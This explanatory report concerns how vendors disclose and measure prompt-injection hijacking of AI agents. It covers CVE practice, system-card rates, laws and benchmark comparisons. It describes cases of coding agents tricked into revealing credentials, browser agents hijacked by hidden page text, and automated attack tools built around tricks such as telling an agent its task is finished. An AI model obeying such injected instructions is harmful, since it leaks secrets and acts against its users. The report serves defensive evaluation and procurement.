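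Red-teaming can't test every path, so it can't guarantee that an agent is safe. But a buyer who limits what a hijacked agent can reach may be able to accept a known failure rate. The loose meaning of "red-teaming" is a more practical problem. A vendor could report "hundreds of hours of expert red-teaming" whether the experts found nothing or hijacked the agent repeatedly. A fair test of whether a report is just for show is whether readers would have found out if the results had been bad. Reports that repeat the same measurements from one model to the next pass this test more easily than reports that choose new ones each time.

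On balance, developers should publish attack success rates for each attack surface, the test design and descriptions of failures, and share working attacks privately with other affected developers. Auditors can then check the published information. The main drawback is embarrassment, which is a poor reason for a company that already runs the tests to withhold this information from its customers.

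### Disclosing a rate and disclosing a flaw

If a vendor reports that 2% of attacks on its coding agent succeed, that figure helps a company decide whether to buy the agent and how much access to give it. But to find out whether version 3.1 has a hole that version 3.2 closes, an engineer who already runs the agent needs the vendor to disclose the individual flaw.

The software industry's routine for this is called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, and then the details become public. The flaw usually gets a CVE identifier, a unique number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. The non-profit MITRE manages the catalogue and the US cybersecurity agency CISA oversees it, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and more than 530 organizations can assign the numbers. Security teams run scanners that compare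 their installed software with the catalogue, so a flaw without a number is easy to miss.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published a prompt injection technique that could make three coding agents reveal credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. He had developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500.

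The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory. Anthropic had received the report in October 2025 and rated the flaw critical. It added to the security notes in its documentation, which few people reread after installing a tool. Customers still on an older version had no obvious way to learn that they were exposed.

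GitHub probably didn't assign a CVE identifier because it didn't regard the finding as the kind of problem that gets one. It first called the finding a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, and later classified it as a known architectural limitation. The companies must have had the means to assign an identifier, since GitHub is itself authorized to do so and had published more than 7,000 in 2026 by early August, which one of its staff believed was a record.

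That view has some merit, because a CVE record normally describes a mistake in particular versions of a product, while an agent that obeys hidden text is doing what language models tend to do. A CVE Program working group has drafted guidance on when prompt injection and other AI flaws should get identifiers. According to CVE Board minutes, the group emphasized that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models. NVIDIA similarly attributes attacks that copy a model through its answers to weaknesses in the service's access controls. By that reasoning, a model's general tendency to follow injected text wouldn't get a CVE identifier, but a coding tool that gives the model secret credentials and lets strangers send it text might well get one.

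Versions are also a problem, because a developer can change a hosted model overnight without the customer installing anything. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, the product through which the reporter reached it and the location. Of these details, most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name.

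The routine also works poorly when several vendors share a flaw. Guan's team had to deal with three companies separately. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared have between 7 and 53 fields, and only eight of the 12 reporting systems coordinate with other organizations after receiving a report. Longpre and colleagues' own system, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher send one form to several developers and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting organizations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about Llama 3.3. It also recommends legal protection for researchers who follow good-faith rules.

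Deciding what to publish about fixes may be the hardest part. Google responded to Guan by adding instructions to its agent's prompt, but Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent still had the same tools. If a fix makes an attack less likely to succeed but leaves the weakness in place, the vendor can't honestly mark the flaw as closed and may be tempted not to report it at all.

Vendors' use of CVE identifiers is changing, though unevenly. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic assigned one to a later prompt injection flaw in Claude Code. OpenAI's policy is to assign them to security flaws in its products that are found outside its standard internal security processes (OpenAI, 2025). The policy therefore seems not to cover flaws that OpenAI's own red-teamers find, even if customers had been exposed to them for months.

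OpenAI and Anthropic also have temporary authority to assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models discover in other companies' software. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, they must notify the supplier before publishing a flaw and say which versions are affected. The pilot doesn't cover flaws in their own agents, but customers of Claude Code or Codex could reasonably expect the same treatment for flaws in those products.

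Assigning a number to every phrase that has hijacked an agent would be useless, and AI-generated reports are already overloading the catalogue. Katie Noble, a member of the program's board, doubts that it can keep up. A workable rule would be to issue an advisory whenever customers can act on the flaw, for example by upgrading, changing a setting or replacing a stolen key. That rule would have covered the flaw in the three coding agents. A slightly higher failure rate in a new model belongs in the system card instead.

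The two forms of disclosure don't replace each other. In its system card, one of the three vendors had predicted the flaw, according to the headline of OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. A customer who had read that card would have known to be careful with the agent, but not that the copy they were already running could leak its keys.

### How the document is written

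Developers can also hide a result by placing it deep in a long card, on page 170 for example. Cards of more than 200 pages are valuable to specialists, and cutting them would remove detail needed to interpret the rates, but most buyers also need a summary. OpenAI's seven-point overview of Astra includes the unwelcome finding about monitoring. On prompt injection, though, OpenAI says only that Astra is "significantly more robust" in the overview, and leaves the 0.21% and 8.5% figures to the full card. A good summary would give the worst relevant figure for each surface, since readers in a hurry are the most likely to be misled by an adjective.

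A vendor can make a product look better without saying anything false by choosing which settings to report. Fortune noticed a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of Astra that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the model's reasoning settings. A failure rate reported this way would be the lowest at any setting, and that setting may not be the default that most customers use.

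When a test becomes too easy, a developer has good reason to replace it, but new results can then no longer be compared directly with those of earlier models. The developer can keep the comparison by running the old test once more alongside the new one. The extra run costs little, and it also shows whether the developer retired the test because models had mastered it or because the latest model did badly on it.

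Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a good example of a company reporting bad news about itself. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and downgraded its assessment of its earlier protection against chemical and biological misuse after finding a gap that had lasted eleven months. Classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lesson also applies to purchasing assistants, because a failure rate measured with safeguards on describes a product only while somebody makes sure they are on.

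In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it didn't have to. His view was moderately positive "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A report can't remove that doubt, however candid it is, so it helps to have an outsider read the unpublished parts.

Redactions are easier to accept when the developer marks and explains them. Anthropic said it removed text from its 2025 pilot risk report either because publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse or because its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit. An internal review team and METR saw the unredacted report and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic used the same grounds in its February 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. The contents page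 of its full Risk Report that month lists one appendix only as redacted, which is frustrating, but readers at least know the appendix exists and can ask about it. The commercial ground deserves particular scrutiny because a developer could also use it to withhold a high failure rate.

Vendors should date and explain their corrections. The change log of the Astra card records that on 22 September OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test. An entry from 9 September records that OpenAI removed a plot comparing models, to reduce confusion. The log would be better if it also linked to earlier versions, since readers can't judge whether a plot was confusing if they can't see it. By contrast, Fortune reported during launch week that OpenAI had quietly raised some of Astra's published scores. Buyers who copy a figure into a risk assessment should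 also save the page it came from.

### A one-page disclosure template

The template below covers one agent in one configuration. A vendor can fill it in from tests it has already run, and a buyer can send it to a vendor that has published nothing. The vendor should mark any field it would otherwise leave blank as "not tested", "tested but not published" or "available under confidentiality", because a blank would let a vendor with a bad result appear not to have run the test.

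| Field | What the vendor states | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and date | Agent, underlying model, versions, how customers reach it, date of test | A rate for another version or product may not apply |
| Surfaces | Each surface the agent can use, tested or not | A good coding result says nothing about the browser |
| Harms | The actions that counted as failures, and who or what judged them | An average can hide the one harm the buyer fears |
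| Attacker | Fixed list, adaptive software or people; whether it trained against this model | Weak attackers produce low rates |
| Scenarios and attempts | Number of each, and whether the model trained on similar scenarios | Few scenarios leave wide uncertainty, and familiar ones flatter the model |
| Hijacking results | Successes and totals, per attempt and per scenario, for each surface | Raw counts let the buyer work out other rates and error margins |
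| Settings and safeguards | Results with safeguards on and off, at default settings; which safeguards the customer must switch on | The buyer may be getting the agent without the protection tested |
| Failures without an attacker | Rate, type of task and whether the tasks invited mistakes | These failures can occur on any working day |
| Useful work | Share of ordinary tasks completed in the same tests | An agent that gives up easily is hard to hijack |
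| Worst failure | What the agent did, without the text that caused it | It shows which permissions to remove and what to log |
| Changes | Results that got worse, and tests dropped or replaced, since the last version | Vendors seldom advertise a decline |
| Outside testers | Names, who paid, what they could see, whether they could publish freely | "Independently tested" can mean very little |
| Withheld material | What is missing, on what grounds, and who has seen it | The buyer can ask for it or ask the reviewer |
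| Flaws and notices | Where to report a flaw, how customers hear of one, when the vendor assigns a CVE identifier | A buyer needs to know when to upgrade |
| Expiry and corrections | Changes that would make the results invalid, and a dated log of edits | A change to the model can make the page obsolete overnight |

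## What laws and voluntary commitments require

No law requires a vendor to complete a disclosure page like this one. Three American states and the European Union require the largest AI developers to write down how they manage risk and publish part of it, and six companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House. Most of these rules cover catastrophes rather than incidents such as the hijacking of a purchasing assistant.

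### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's main duties start a year later. The three laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will offer those models in the three states anyway.

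The laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The threshold for harm is also high. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

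A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model. Much of that report is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can put all this in a system card. The laws don't require the number of attempts, the strength of the attacker, or results with safeguards on and off.

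Developers give some information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The states will publish yearly summaries that anonymize and combine the incidents, so buyers won't learn which company had one.

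Few agent failures would count as critical safety incidents. The definition covers injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Even the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not qualify unless it involved that kind of deception.

Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois act both set maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law without risking them.

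The laws also ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and prohibit large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A vendor that misreported how often strangers could hijack its email assistant would probably not violate either ban, though it might violate ordinary laws against deceiving customers.

### What auditors will check in Illinois

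Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a broader shift away from relying on developers' own reports.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies, so the auditor still faces some pressure to be lenient.

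Auditors can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may require them to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the state a redacted copy. Any unredacted report or auditor's working papers that the state obtains are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

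The auditor reports whether the developer substantially met its duties under the act, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The act doesn't require the auditor to attack a model or measure how often attacks succeed. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its framework without finding out how the developer's browser agent handles a malicious page. The value of the audit depends largely on what the developer promised in the framework.

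### How much the frameworks promise

Developers' frameworks have so far promised little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

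A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the median company's shortfall therefore comes from not making promises that at least one competitor had already made, even if nuclear-industry standards are too demanding for such a young field.

The study assesses transparency as part of risk governance, along with audits, board oversight, decision-making and risk culture. The median governance score was 20%, while a company combining the best practices found across all 12 companies would have scored 75%, the widest gap in any of the four areas. The governance score also reflects factors such as whether a company has a risk officer, so it is not a measure of published test results alone. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which is the purpose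 of open-ended red-teaming.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and several companies have since revised those frameworks. A company could have earned a perfect score without disclosing how often its agents were hijacked.

The study also points to a weakness in the state laws. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. All three states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so developers have a reason to keep the language vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. A developer could promise in its framework to publish hijacking rates, and might then be legally bound to do so, but it has little reason to make that promise.

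### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

The technical documentation required by the EU AI Act has to describe any red-teaming. Providers must give it to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request, but don't have to publish it. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model get separate information about its capabilities and limitations. The Act's list of required contents for that information includes the model's intended tasks and how to integrate it, but not the results of attacks. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever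 is higher, for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

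A separate part of the Act comes closest to requiring vendors to disclose a hijacking rate. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Article 13 requires the vendor to tell its customers what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested the system against. A vendor whose agent reads applicants' CVs would find it hard to describe the agent's cybersecurity honestly without mentioning instructions hidden in CVs.

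The vendor must put this information in its instructions for use. In areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, it must also enter those instructions in a public EU database. The Act doesn't require the instructions to include an attack success rate. An ordinary purchasing assistant would not usually count as high-risk. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so buyers should check the current start date before relying on these duties. The proposal didn't change when the duties for general-purpose models began.

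### Commitments to the White House

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

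The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) also reports a January date for board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, so missing a deadline would embarrass a company but would not lead to a fine.

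None of these deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditors find. A company could meet them all while its customers learned only that it had hired an auditor. The audit also would not automatically satisfy Illinois, which accepts a federal substitute for its own rules only if the substitute requires substantially equivalent audits.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for a separate, voluntary process for vetting models before release, and would share the details only with a select group of companies. Federal officials also have testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials may therefore know more about a model's weaknesses than the companies that buy agents built on it.

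### Where an agent vendor falls outside

None of the laws or voluntary commitments in the table requires a company to publish how often attackers can hijack its enterprise agent. The table covers the main duties of large developers, and the EU row is for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| | Who is bound | What they must write | What is public | What only an authority sees | Maximum penalty |
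|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Framework; report on each new model | Framework and model report, with redactions | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus an ownership and contact statement | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
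| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | The same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | The same, plus any unredacted audit papers the state obtains | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models presumed or found to pose systemic risk | Technical documentation; under the Code, a framework and model reports | Summaries, where necessary | Full documentation and reports; serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
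| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Standards for internal controls | No deadline for publishing findings | No filing among the deadlines | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers under the New York law. The law would therefore not apply to a software company that sells a purchasing assistant built on Claude, accessed through Anthropic's API, regardless of the company's revenue or number of customers. California and Illinois also define a frontier developer by who trains the model.

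Many vendors also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. California's definition covers a company only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A vendor that fine-tunes someone else's model on a few thousand purchase orders would use a tiny fraction of that.

A frontier developer that sells its own agent is covered, but mainly for catastrophic risk. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send last year's prices to a competitor, the customer may lose a contract, but the damage will be far less than $1 billion. The agent has arguably evaded its user's control, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the thresholds for injury and damage still apply.

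If a developer decides that hijacked agents could contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack and includes prompt injection in its risk assessment, it has to publish a summary of the results. But it can choose which measure to report and leave out results for the browser. The hijacking rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for each surface therefore seem to go well beyond what the state laws require.

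California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, since few small vendors could cause one. However, the law leaves out many of the vendors buyers know least about. Enterprise agents had the most blank safety entries in the 2025 index. The California Department of Technology has been collecting views on the law's definitions and must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027. Those definitions concern who trains frontier models, so changing them is unlikely to extend the law to companies that only build on those models.

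### Standards and certificates for agents

Technical standards are more likely than these laws to produce comparable hijacking rates. In January 2026 CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public for information on securing AI agents, including threats such as indirect prompt injection, ways to measure an agent's security, and ways to limit and monitor an agent in use. In February CAISI announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and research on agent security. NIST's cybersecurity centre also sought comments on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. This work could lead to a shared test method, but it doesn't oblige any vendor to run a test.

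A NIST standard could still affect what developers write. The state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but the laws don't name any. According to an analysis of SB 53 on Mondaq, developers would probably start with NIST's guidance on generative AI and with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. If NIST produced a standard for testing agents, large developers might have to explain how they used it, at least where it applied to catastrophic risk.

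ISO 42001 is the certificate buyers are most likely to see. It shows that a company has policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews for its AI systems. Like SOC 2 and ISO 27001, it sets no limit on how often attacks succeed.

AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, requires outside testing of how well an agent resists adversarial attacks. The certificate shows that the agent passed, but a buyer needs the test report to find out how many attacks succeeded.

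## Comparing rates from different vendors

No standard yet requires vendors to measure hijacking in the same way, so buyers have to check whether two published rates are comparable, and usually they aren't. Some comparisons still hold despite differences between the tests, because those differences favored the agent that did worse.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must represent comparable quantities (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical study would lack conceptual coherence if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't make them comparable.

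One jailbreak study compared success rates based on different numbers of attempts. It reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 chatbot and a rival method on 31%. But the researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new method, eight at each of 49 settings, and judged the most promising one. With the rival method, they generated only one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%. The new method may still be better, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that.

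Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 answers to each request at every setting. Their judge counted close to 20% of answers as harmful at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose with randomness. Two vendors could therefore find the same rate per attempt but very different rates within 49 attempts, only because one tested with more randomness.

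A test lacks measurement validity when it counts the wrong things. Another study used 160 "harmful" requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its 10 requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A test of agents would have the same flaw if it counted an action as a hijack when the user would have approved it.

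An automated judge's error rates can also differ between models. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of outcomes correctly for both. For model A, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures. For model B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The reported attack success rates will be 46% for A and 60% for B, although the models are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study with a similar problem, in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful. They recommend that testers report the judge's error rates separately for each model.

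### A score of 0.963 and a rate of 31.5%

In the spring of 2026, a buyer might have compared OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's 31.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser. Because a higher robustness score is better, the buyer would first have to subtract it from 1 to get a failure rate, which is 3.7%. Comparing the two rates makes Opus 4.8 look more than eight times as easy to hijack as GPT-5.5.

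The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow because, as VentureBeat pointed out, the surfaces and attackers were different. The two companies also counted differently. OpenAI gave one score, while Anthropic gave the share of attempts that succeeded, with 10 attempts per scenario. The same browser test gives 63% when counted by scenario.

Equal rates can be just as misleading. Three models have a published rate of about 3.7%: GPT-5.5 on connectors, GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, and Claude Opus 5 in the browser with safeguards off. But on a Gray Swan test of both Sol and Opus 5, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5.

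### Two rates for GPT-6 Astra

A single model can also have very different rates on different tests. OpenAI reported a rate of 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and an estimated 8.5% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark.

The number of attempts explains only part of the gap. At a 0.21% success rate, 15 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.9979^15, or about 3.1%, chance of at least one success. That chance can't exceed 15 times the average success rate per attempt, so to reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have succeeded at least 0.57% of the time on average, nearly three times GPT-Red's rate.

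Safeguards don't explain the rest of the difference, because OpenAI gave Gray Swan a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which should have lowered the 8.5%, if anything. Gray Swan's attacks don't seem to be stronger in general either. When Anthropic ran a smaller set of them against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% of single attempts succeeded, slightly less than GPT-Red's 3.77% against the same model.

Training is a more likely explanation, because OpenAI used GPT-Red, one of the two attackers, to train Astra to resist injections. The 8.5% is therefore probably the better guide to how Astra would handle attackers it wasn't trained against. A buyer could still ask whether OpenAI also trained on attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues describing the competition behind the benchmark has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

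The two tests rank the three versions of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders. In the GPT-Red results that TechRepublic reported, the versions were almost equally vulnerable, with Luna slightly ahead and Sol, the flagship, last. The gaps were much wider on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attack success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A buyer choosing among them should give more weight to the Gray Swan results.

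News coverage can mix single-attempt and multi-attempt rates in one sentence. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the German IT company ctsd, says Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections but failed against 8.5% of indirect ones. The first figure is for single attempts and the second is for 15 attempts. In OpenAI's own tests, the failure rates per attempt were 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones. That gap is large, but about 40 times smaller than the article implies.

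### One benchmark, two sets of attacks

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark is the closest thing to a shared test, but Anthropic and OpenAI have reported results on different versions of it. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. Contestants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool use. In July, Anthropic reported results on 1,130 of these attacks, all from the first quarter of 2026. That set excluded duplicates and contained attacks that had worked against many models. In September, OpenAI reported results on 1,810 attacks, some from a later competition in April.

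The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts.

| Model | Anthropic's set (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's set (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0%, safeguards off | 4.8%, according to ctsd |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6%, safeguards off | No figure |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8%, safeguards off | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5%, safeguards off | No figure |
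| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9%, safeguards off | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not yet released | 8.5%, safeguards on |
| Muse Spark | 16.5%, public version | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0%, public version | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8%, public version | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4%, public version | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9%, public version | No figure |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from a chart that The Decoder reproduced. The 4.8% for Opus 5 is the least certain entry. ctsd reports it alongside Astra's 8.5%, presumably for the same attacks, but the text of OpenAI's system card gives rates only for Astra and Sol. It is also unclear whether Opus 5 had safeguards on in that test.

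Both models tested on the two vendors' attack sets did worse on OpenAI's. A buyer who compared the 2.0% for Opus 5 on Anthropic's card with the 8.5% for Astra on OpenAI's would conclude that Astra was more than four times as easy to hijack. If the 4.8% for Opus 5 on OpenAI's set is right, Astra was still easier to hijack with the same attacks, but less than twice as easy.

In its comparison with other companies' models, Anthropic tested Claude models without extra safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public versions, which may have included some. This is a flaw, but it strengthens Anthropic's conclusion, because any safeguards would have helped the competitors and Opus 5 still had the lowest attack success rate. Anthropic also notes that attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against Sol with one attempt and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 with 15. Fewer attempts favour Sol,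 so the result is convincing for these attacks.

The table omits Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because Anthropic warns that the model's result isn't directly comparable. The attacks came from a competition in which contestants had targeted that model, so they include some written to beat it.

Small gaps between the Claude models mean little. Mythos 5 was 0.6 points behind Opus 5. If all 28 scenarios count equally, raising the attacker's chance of success by 17 points in one scenario would produce that gap. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own computer-use test, where Opus 5 without extended thinking seemed to do worse with safeguards on (0.43%) than off (0.39%). The difference was one successful attack in 2,800 attempts.

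Buyers therefore need more than Gray Swan's name to identify a test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 10 attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time. In the public competition, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded, but an attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Gray Swan says earlier research had largely ignored this condition.

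Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site with results for many models, already lists version 2.0 of the indirect injection benchmark. A buyer who receives a "Gray Swan score" should ask for the version, the number of attacks and the number of attempts.

### Finished products and models bought through an API

An attack success rate for a finished product can hide large differences between the underlying models. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded against either Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with auto mode on. With safeguards off and extended thinking on, the rate was 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5.

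The choice between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 made no difference to the test result for a company using Claude Cowork with auto mode. It could matter a lot to a vendor that uses the API without those safeguards, because Mythos 5, though more capable, was about 32 times as easy to hijack as Sonnet 5 on this measure.

Anthropic measured the safeguards-off rates inside Cowork's own software, so they aren't quite API rates either. Another vendor's agent will have different instructions, tools and permissions, but these rates are still a better starting point for it than the 0% for auto mode.

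Comparing two vendors is most misleading when one rate is for a protected product and the other is for a bare model. The buyer should then look or ask for the first vendor's rate without protections or the second vendor's rate with them. If neither vendor will supply one, the buyer can conclude only that the protected product did better than the bare model, which is to be expected.

### Thousands of attacks, or one attack thousands of times

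A vendor that reports testing its agent against thousands of successful attacks may be counting many rewordings of the same attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both tended to find one trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, and then reword it.

The researchers ran PISmith and RL-Hammer on 560 practice tasks against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith's success rate was 68.75% and RL-Hammer's was 33.39%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The team then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies against three new kinds of attack. The strongest of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks and the other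 copy in 11.

A gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance, but Zorz notes that the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups the team tried. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these rewarded differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

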